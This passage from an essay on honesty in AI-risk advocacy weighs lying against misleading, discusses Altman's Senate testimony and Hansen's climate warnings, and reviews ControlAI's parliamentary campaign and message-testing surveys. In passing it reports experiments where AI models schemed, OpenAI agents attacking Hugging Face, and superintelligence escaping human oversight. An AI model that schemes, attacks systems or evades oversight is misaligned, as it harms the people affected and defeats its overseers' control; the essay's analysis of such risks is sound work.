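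Other philosophers do think the difference between lying and misleading matters. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, would condemn lying more strongly because someone caught lying loses credibility both in what she says and in what she implies, while someone caught misleading may still be believed when she says something outright. If Webber is right, a legislator who learns about the 25% can go on trusting the adviser's facts about pathogens, but will have to question her directly about everything else. *Better lie* argues that misleading is worse, because a misleader exploits more trust than a liar does by relying on the listener's willingness to work out what she means. Viebahn examines Sam Berstler's view that liars, unlike misleaders, are unfair to other speakers, and objects that some lies aren't unfair in this way. Philosophers haven't settled whether lying or misleading is worse, but none of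 these views does much to excuse an adviser who meant to mislead.

### The minimum-wage objection

The best-known reply to Leahy and Alfour is an analogy in which someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere.

The comparison works because everyone knows that campaigners ask for what they might get, so nobody infers from a demand for $15 that $15 is enough. If a journalist asks the campaigner whether she would like more, she can say so. She becomes dishonest if she tells voters that $15 is all a worker needs, or calls people who want $20 extremists while privately agreeing with them. ARC's description of its RSP proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" is a borderline case. RSPs fall between a moratorium and doing nothing, but a reader could easily conclude that everyone at ARC thought a moratorium went too far.

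The comparison also covers only views about what should be done. Voters already know about low pay, and the campaigner hides nothing about it, whereas the adviser keeps quiet about a danger. She is more like an engineer who thinks a bridge has a one in four chance of collapsing but asks the council only for new railings, because it will pay for those. The request is honest and the railings may be worth having, but the councillors are deciding what to do about the bridge without knowing the engineer's most important belief about it.

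An engineer would normally have measurements, while the adviser has a judgement that many experts reject. That is a reason for her to tell the legislator that experts disagree, but it doesn't justify telling him nothing. The comparison with the wage campaigner does fit her if she gives him her estimate and then asks for a modest testing rule.

Another reader called the commenter pedantic for objecting to the word "lie" instead of discussing the substance. The commenter replied that loaded definitions make it harder for people to exchange ideas and find out what is true. The word also matters because an insider accused of lying can point to her true sentences without addressing whether she misled anyone.

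### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to an adviser who puts the risk of extinction at 25%.

| What she does | Lie, as traditionally defined? | Attempt to deceive? | Lie, as Leahy and Alfour define it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly declines to give a p(doom) | No | No | Only if the refusal predictably suggests a low number |
| Raises only bioweapons | No | If she wants him to think they are her main fear | If he will predictably think so |
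| Calls an RSP adequate while thinking it is not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denies her belief when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells two audiences different things | If she believes one of the statements is false | If she relies on them not comparing notes | If either audience is predictably misled |

A policy professional who says "I'd rather not put a number on it" when asked about extinction risk shows the listener that she is holding something back, and he can press her. She may instead have no number she trusts, but she can still say that she takes the possibility seriously. If she adds that no serious person gives such numbers, she is saying something false.

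A policy professional discussing a responsible scaling policy (RSP) with a legislator can truthfully call it a good first step even if she thinks it falls far short. But if the legislator replies that the companies seem to have the problem under control, and she nods, she has endorsed something she doesn't believe.

Someone who is asked a direct question can rarely stay silent innocently, but can still evade it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" as an example of a true statement meant to imply a falsehood, in this case that there had never been such a relationship. An adviser asked whether she fears extinction could mislead in the same way by replying that she works on biosecurity.

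Speaking differently to different audiences is the hardest case to judge, since everyone does it. Alfour treats it as a warning sign, but concedes that people who do it may not feel they are lying, because they are stressing different parts of what they believe. One test is whether either audience would feel cheated after reading a transcript of the other meeting. If the adviser tells donors that her group exists to prevent extinction and tells legislators that it exists to prevent bioterrorism, the legislators would have good reason to complain. Alfour recommends moving important conversations into more public settings and asking concrete questions, which makes it harder to give each audience a different account.

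### Altman's answer to Blumenthal

In May 2023 a U.S. Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus about how to regulate AI. All three were under oath, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. In his opening statement Altman spoke of "serious risks" and proposed that the government consider licensing powerful models, but he didn't mention extinction.

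Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was chairing, then quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

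Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant effect that was hard to predict, and thought future jobs would be better. He said people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He called for government action to soften the effects. He didn't name his biggest nightmare or correct Blumenthal's reading of the quotation. Montgomery also talked about jobs, and described IBM's training programmes.

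When Marcus's turn came, he discussed labels for AI systems and then the long-term effect on employment. He ended by saying he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and he thought it was "germane to find out".

When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks, and that jobs really did matter. He said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about that. Senator Josh Hawley then took over the questioning.

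Nothing in these answers is clearly a lie on the traditional definition. Altman may well have believed everything he said about jobs, and Blumenthal had asked two questions at once, so Altman could have answered the second and forgotten the first. He may also have changed his mind since making the earlier statement. Even so, he let Blumenthal keep thinking that a warning about human survival might have been about unemployment. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, a forum user's notes, points out that he didn't correct the misunderstanding.

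Altman's second answer is harder to defend, because by then Marcus had explicitly raised the question Altman hadn't answered. "Significant harm to the world" could mean mass unemployment, a stolen election or the death of everyone, so Blumenthal could keep his original interpretation. Altman made his view public the same month by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but he didn't state it in this exchange, when the senators asked him in person.

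The senator had also just read the plain warning aloud, and he still replaced the danger it described with one he already knew. An adviser who reasons that a legislator can look up her public views should expect him to make the same substitution.

### Hansen on scientific reticence

Altman was answering a question, but the adviser has to decide whether to raise extinction when nobody has asked. Climate scientists argued about a similar problem well before AI policy staff did. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist Hansen (2007) describes testifying in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed, demanding that he "Name one!" He couldn't do so on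 the spot, though he had sensed from conversations and emails that the relevant scientists were deeply concerned.

Hansen thought scientists had learned to be cautious. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and those who played down the danger seemed to him to get research funding more easily. He called this the "John Mercer effect". After he published his own warning in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

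He also describes how other people's silence can make one speaker look wrong. A 1989 article in *Science* was titled "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Scientists at a conference told its author that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was probably under way, and that it bothered them to have a colleague "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's hometown read the article and felt bad for him, apparently believing it had shown he was wrong. Leahy and Alfour say much the same happened to them when they asked for a halt.

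Cautious officials can mislead people even when they say what they have left out. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres this century. It stated that the figure excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which it couldn't estimate, but many news reports said that the forecast had come down. To show how much the excluded part might matter, Hansen supposed that ice sheets added 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 and that this amount doubled every decade. The total after nine decades would be about five metres (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres). He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time.

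Many scientists disliked this kind of argument. Richard Alley, a lead author of the IPCC report, said people had urged his group to extrapolate but "we don't know enough to give an answer". New findings soon seemed to support the IPCC's caution, including the slowing of a Greenland glacier, though Hansen thought this proved no more than a cold spell does about global warming. According to a news report carried by BioEd Online, other scientists were uncomfortable with Hansen's impatience with scientific caution.

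Hansen nevertheless concluded that scientists have a responsibility to warn the public before the proof is complete. The public and policymakers most needed to know about the danger, but they knew far less about it than the scientists did. Ice sheets and energy systems also change slowly, so by the time scientists were certain, it could be too late to stop the damage. Both reasons apply to an adviser who believes that AI may soon escape human control and that the legislator has never heard this. But Hansen could point to satellite measurements and a record of past sea levels. An estimate of extinction risk rests much more on judgement, so the adviser has a duty to present it as a judgement and to say that others disagree.

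Hansen said individual scientists could choose to stay within a "comfort zone" instead of campaigning. He put the responsibility on scientists as a community and proposed a plainly written report from the National Academy of Sciences. The 2023 statement on extinction partly serves the same purpose for AI. An adviser who doesn't want to argue the case herself can give the statement to the legislator, but she should say she agrees with it, or he may take her silence to mean that she doesn't.

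### Witnesses, officials, lobbyists and employees

A witness has the clearest duty, because a legislature calls her to find out what she knows. She should answer the question it asks and correct any misreading of her words. Alfour mentions someone who argued that lies of omission aren't lies, since the courtroom oath has to add "the whole truth" as a separate promise. That may be right about the word "lie", but it doesn't help a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth. According to Barber, Saul sees no moral difference between lying and misleading except under oath, where Saul allows that lying can be worse. A witness who misleads may therefore do less wrong than a perjurer, but she still hasn't told the legislature what she knows.

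A civil servant speaks for a department, and can reasonably leave her own estimate of extinction risk out of its publications. Hansen thought reticence was fine for the IPCC, whose reports need the agreement of most of the world's governments. But this applies only to public statements. The minister relies on her to warn him about dangers he hasn't thought of, so if she believes one could kill everyone, she should tell him privately, even if he then decides the department will say nothing.

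Lobbyists have more freedom to choose which arguments to present, for the reason Carson gives about negotiators. A legislator who meets a trade association's lobbyist knows that he will hear the arguments that suit its members, so he infers little from what the lobbyist leaves out. This excuse depends on his knowing whom he is dealing with, and it doesn't cover false statements that he has reason to rely on. The think tank adviser can't easily use it. She gets her half-hour because the legislator regards her as an expert who will tell him what matters. If she wants a lobbyist's freedom, she should tell him that she is there to promote a particular bill.

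A junior employee of an AI company has the strongest excuse for saying nothing, since she may lose her job if she speaks. Alfour understands why such people lie, but thinks that having to lie is a strong sign that they should leave. Many of them could avoid lying by declining to speak for the company on the subject. An employee whose job is to assure legislators that the company's safety policy is adequate doesn't have that option. If she thinks the policy is inadequate, she has to say so, change jobs or lie.

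Chief executives can't claim the same protection. They decide what their companies say, and if they fear that their own products could cause human extinction, they owe a warning to the people they are exposing to that danger, even if no one asks for one. Altman therefore had more reason than the other two witnesses to volunteer his worst fear.

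## How lawmakers respond when told plainly

The largest body of evidence on how lawmakers respond when told about extinction risk comes from ControlAI, which by June 2026 had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Its fullest records are from Britain, where it asked parliamentarians to sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

### How ControlAI got its meetings

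ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others as well. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept following up with people who didn't answer, assuming they had missed her email. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. After each briefing she tries to ask whether a colleague might be interested too.

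*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later post she wrote as García Martínez, gives a fuller count. She held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, and 140 of them were first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the first briefings, and she met only their staff at the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

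A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction and explains its signatories' concerns. She says even developers can't see how an AI system works by inspecting it, and she describes experiments in which AI models schemed. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that these products are safe before the public uses them. She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them.

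Some of her listeners doubted that AI was powerful enough to matter. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others thought the problem was too big for them, since governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. One interrupted her halfway through to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, so she now addresses that question earlier.

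None of these people told García Martínez that extinction was a ridiculous subject, but that proves little. She warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that her idea is stupid or that she wasted their time. She therefore ignores compliments and looks at whether they introduce her to a colleague, offer to sponsor an event or sign the statement.

### What they signed

The British campaign statement has three parts:

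1. Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
2. Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security".
3. Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

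When ControlAI showed this text to some staffers and MPs, they all said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it. ControlAI kept the word anyway, because leading experts had described the danger that way and she did not want to change their message. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

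So the staffers were wrong, but the statement is milder than it first looks. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and anyone can confirm that they said it. In their own voice, the signatories claim only that superintelligence would threaten security. The statement calls for regulation that the government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

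Supporters often stress security. Sobel, a Labour MP and the campaign's most active ally in the Commons, describes the signatories as recognising superintelligence as "a global and national security threat" and supporting binding regulation. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese AI models. She then raised the "far more existential risk" of superintelligence, but her description of success included serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of the threat. Parliamentarians may sign for several reasons, and it isn't possible to tell from their signatures how much the fear of extinction influenced them.

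### Who signed, and when

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had met about 70 parliamentarians, and a third of them had signed. The total passed 100 that December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, with 93 signatories at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. More had signed by the end of July.

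*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, puts the conversion rate at about 48.5% in its May 2026 figures. The rate covers only politicians who had a meeting and had not backed the campaign beforehand.

ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if every one had been a first meeting with a single politician who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come some other way. The co-authors estimate that emails from constituents produced perhaps five to ten, and many of the rest presumably came through colleagues who had already signed.

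The same rough arithmetic suggests lawmakers became easier to persuade. The first 70 meetings produced about 23 signatures, or a third. That leaves 55 signatures from the next 90 meetings, or about 60%, which is nearly twice the earlier rate.

García Martínez says that the first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters felt they were taking a greater risk and had no colleagues to point to. The number of supporters grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50, and then supporters began to introduce their colleagues, so each new signature took less work. This fits Leahy and Alfour's account of the Overton window. But ControlAI's staff were also getting better at explaining the danger, and AI was improving quickly. García Martínez adds that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt whether existing law was good enough. The signature counts alone can't show how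 much each of these causes contributed.

### What the briefings can and cannot settle

The clearest result is that insiders, including MPs and their staff, were wrong to predict that no British lawmaker would go near the word "extinction". This fits Soares's theory, which implies that experienced people will be too pessimistic about how lawmakers react. But it is a single prediction from an unstated number of people, and García Martínez herself warns against trusting feedback from a small sample.

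ControlAI also found that meetings became easier to get, and it went on to brief the prime minister's office. This is some evidence against insiders' expectation that they would lose access by speaking plainly. But ControlAI was a newcomer with no access to lose, so its experience doesn't show what would happen to the reputation of a think-tank analyst who has advised the same minister on biosecurity for five years.

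The lawmakers also chose to take the meeting. Miotti (2026), who founded and runs ControlAI, writes that the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. There are about 1,700, counting the devolved legislatures, so 160 meetings reached at most about a tenth of them. Most of the others were probably busy, but a parliamentarian who thinks superintelligence is nonsense is less likely than a curious one to spend 45 minutes hearing about it. The adviser's legislator may have agreed to hear about biosecurity, and he might be less patient with a change of subject.

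ControlAI's success rate of 48.5% can't confirm Soares's claim that plain speech works better than framing, because no parliamentarians heard a softer pitch for comparison. If ControlAI had told half of them only about cyberattacks and bioweapons, then asked them to support the same regulation, perhaps 30% would have signed, or perhaps 70%. With 80 meetings in each group, it could probably have detected a gap of 20 percentage points, though not one of five. But it would have had to give half the parliamentarians the kind of briefing it considers misleading.

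García Martínez also opens meetings differently from how Soares recommends. He wants people to say how bad the situation looks to them, while she relies on the authority of the people who signed the 2023 statement. Her results are good evidence for citing famous signatories when raising extinction, but much weaker evidence of how a legislator would react if an adviser told him that she personally puts the risk at 25%.

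ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement calls only for binding regulation. García Martínez says that ControlAI could talk more directly about a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. She also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and to compromise on the rest. ControlAI described the danger in full but asked for a remedy that many politicians could accept, and this approach to the remedy is close to the patience that tlevin recommends.

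García Martínez rejects tailoring her message to a member's party. She says that anyone who tells Conservative and Labour members different things will lose the trust of both when they compare what they heard. She noticed few differences between the parties. A member's background in computing, or a child who worked in technology, affected a meeting more than party did.

All of these figures come from ControlAI or from people who work with it. Outsiders can check many of the signatures because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists supporters by name, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. But to check the conversion rate, they would also need a list of the people who were briefed and didn't sign.

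### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatories was a lot, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft. They declare all of this as an obvious potential conflict of interest, and they say that they published the work openly so that others could criticise it.

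Two of the eight are hard to compare because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors and Greenpeace collected them from voters. The table shows the other six. The yearly rates are the co-authors' totals divided by the number of years.

| Campaign | What it wanted from lawmakers | Lawmakers | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
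| ControlAI | Sign its statement | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign letters against net-zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Results UK | Join parliamentary groups | over 375 | 40 years | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Affiliate with broad principles | 80, once over 130 | 15 years | 5 |

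The co-authors conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers as fast as any campaign in the group, or nearly so, despite having fewer advantages. About three of its staff worked on the British Parliament, while Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, whereas superintelligence was new to most politicians. Before ControlAI's campaign, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

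Counting only MPs makes ControlAI look less exceptional. It had the support of about 46 after 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour gathered 192 in five and a half years, also 35 a year, and the People's Pledge gathered 87 in one year. The rest of ControlAI's total came from the House of Lords, whose members don't face voters, and from devolved legislatures, which have no vote on bills at Westminster. The overall rate also depends on the starting date. The co-authors count from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support that September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 a year to 75.

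The co-authors rate both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as demanding. That seems generous to ControlAI, whose supporters asked the government to keep a promise, while Zero Hour's backed a particular bill. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of plain speech, because the campaigns served different causes and used different methods. ControlAI may owe much of its speed to three people who wrote to everyone and kept following up.

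### The United States, Canada and Germany

ControlAI asks for more in the United States, where its staff tell lawmakers that superintelligence could cause extinction and that governments should prohibit its development worldwide. According to lgonza and the co-author, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. Those 18 are about 3% of Congress's 535 voting members.

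Those figures show that American offices will listen to a blunt warning, but not how many agree with it. In its summary of this work, ControlAI reports the number of briefings and the 195,000 messages constituents have sent, but gives no number of American supporters to compare with Britain's 125.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which Miotti, Connor Leahy and Malo Bourgon of MIRI gave evidence. Miotti says ControlAI's work led to these hearings. Holding a hearing goes further than agreeing in a meeting because it gives the subject public time, but committee members need not accept the testimony. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany, and by March 2026 it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers across the two countries, up from about 50 two months earlier.

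Jason Green-Lowe, who has lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, gives a more mixed picture of Washington in 2025 posts that García Martínez quotes. In December 2024 he met people from at least five offices who were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of the House who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

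Green-Lowe concludes that most politicians will never understand the danger of superintelligence unless someone goes to Washington to tell them in person. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. His stories support Alfour's claim that lawmakers are mostly uninformed rather than hostile. But they are about gaps in basic knowledge, so they don't show how the same offices reacted to a warning about extinction. A lawmaker who has just learned what a data centre is may need several more meetings before he can judge such a warning.

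A politician who hears about the danger may still not commit to a pause. After Vice President J. D. Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. A footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* recounts the exchange. Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the real issue, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance seemed intent on a suicidal race.

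### Praise for a blunt book

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky ran an informal test when they sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title blunter than anything in ControlAI's statement. Soares thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. The seventh cited a lack of time, which Soares concedes may have been a polite refusal.

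The response was much better than Soares had expected. Even people with only a very slight connection to him and Yudkowsky responded well. They reached one economist through a friend who had grown up with the son of another well-connected person in the field. Soares recalls that almost everyone they approached in this way thought the subject important, and that most offered a solid endorsement. He can't give a proper success rate because the table he and Yudkowsky tried to keep of their attempts soon became disorganized.

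Other groups were much less forthcoming. Few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it publicly.

The results therefore look best among people who had little to lose by being quoted. They also come from readers whom the authors picked, and there are only seven. The LessWrong curator was only moderately convinced by the essay. Soares's friend who had worked on SB 1047 was more impressed, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. Even this friend was not sure the bill should have been bolder, because a message that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

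Private praise from a member of Congress is hard to interpret. It may be the ordinary politeness that García Martínez warns about, or it may be sincere praise from someone who doesn't want to go first. American politicians have good reason to hesitate, since technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 elections against candidates who seemed unfriendly to AI. The early signatories in Britain felt exposed too, and García Martínez overcame this by asking each parliamentarian for a definite public act, then showing the next one the names of those who had already signed. The members of Congress who read the book had no such list of colleagues.

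### From a signature to a law

Some British signatories have gone well beyond the statement. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" and to prevent its development in Britain. He had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading a book about it, so a briefing can't fully explain his position. Peers had also begun to use one another's arguments. In a second debate three weeks later, also on Parallel Parliament, a speaker repeated a colleague's comparison with the Warnock committee, which proposed limits on human embryo research before scientists were able to reach them.

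Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary and a supporter of the campaign, called for a prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, writing that superintelligence could "extinguish humanity". These politicians gave the warning themselves, whereas the campaign statement only attributes it to experts.

Legislative proposals followed, including an amendment to a government cyber security bill that Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties put forward on 18 March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives its definition of superintelligence, which includes the ability to "escape human oversight". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch.

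On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

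That letter gives a rough idea of how many supporters of regulation will accept a ban. By May, 93 members of the two houses had signed a call for regulation, and in September more than 70 signed a call for a ban. The comparison is imperfect because the signatories may not be the same people, and because by September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Still, support did not collapse when ControlAI asked for what it really wanted, which suggests that most of the earlier signatories were not just being polite.

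The UK government said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, because Parliament gives them so little time. In late September, American lawmakers introduced two bills to ban superintelligence, and both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

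ControlAI had spent most of its effort on people who can't pass a law by themselves. A backbencher can sign a statement, make a speech or introduce a bill, but a British government with a majority decides which bills get through. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

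Burnham eventually issued his own warning, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that Alfour had criticised for leaving extinction out of a report. The institute wrote of a loss of control with "potentially significant consequences for harm", and called its conclusion highly uncertain.

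## What experiments, surveys and campaigns show about alarming messages

There is no conversion rate for a milder briefing to compare with ControlAI's 48.5%, but researchers have compared how members of the public respond to different messages about AI. Most of these researchers recorded what people said soon after reading or hearing a message, and hardly any of their subjects were politicians.

### Extinction against jobs and children

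*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) reports the worst result for plain speech about extinction risk. The researchers wanted to know which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

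Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 screens of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. Each person therefore saw every message about three times, usually alongside different ones. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message as excellent.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children did nearly as well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it ranked only fourth of six. The results are somewhat encouraging for advisers who talk about bioweapons, because the weapons theme did better than existential risk and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

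But the scores are relative. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still had to call some of them the least compelling, so a message could rank last and still persuade people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the score for its whole theme. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, which makes it less likely that extinction scored badly only because of poor wording.

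Nobody had to sign anything, either. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore worry people a lot without producing many petitions.

The researchers explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

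They hope that anger over such cases will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots, so they want campaigners to deliberately link each scandal to wider regulation. That will be hard for a campaigner who never mentions the larger danger.

PauseAI's experience seems to conflict with the survey, since its copyright message failed to recruit artists and its campaigner came to think that extinction should come first. Both results could be right, because a petition needs many people who care a little, while a volunteer movement needs a few who care a lot. Suppose one listener in a hundred joins after hearing about extinction and nobody joins after hearing about copyright. PauseAI should then talk about extinction, even if the other 99 listeners found it the least compelling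 message they heard. But the campaigner didn't try children's safety, one of the two themes that did best in the survey, so PauseAI's failure with copyright is little evidence about that theme.

### What made catastrophe believable

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they respond well or badly to. Engagious played its scripts to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

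The July script told listeners to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

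The executives' names therefore failed to persuade the group that most needed convincing. García Martínez's list of signatories might do better, because it includes scientists, whose names Engagious did not test. The August result suggests adding an incident that the listener can look up.

The two rounds differed in other ways, however. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. It always began with present concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, so its results can't show what would happen if a speaker began with extinction.

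Participants in the July study supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". This result favours the defenders of framing, since people evidently don't need to hear about extinction before they support modest rules, but it doesn't help campaigners who want a worldwide halt.

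On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a blunt 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and put the main counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

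The change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

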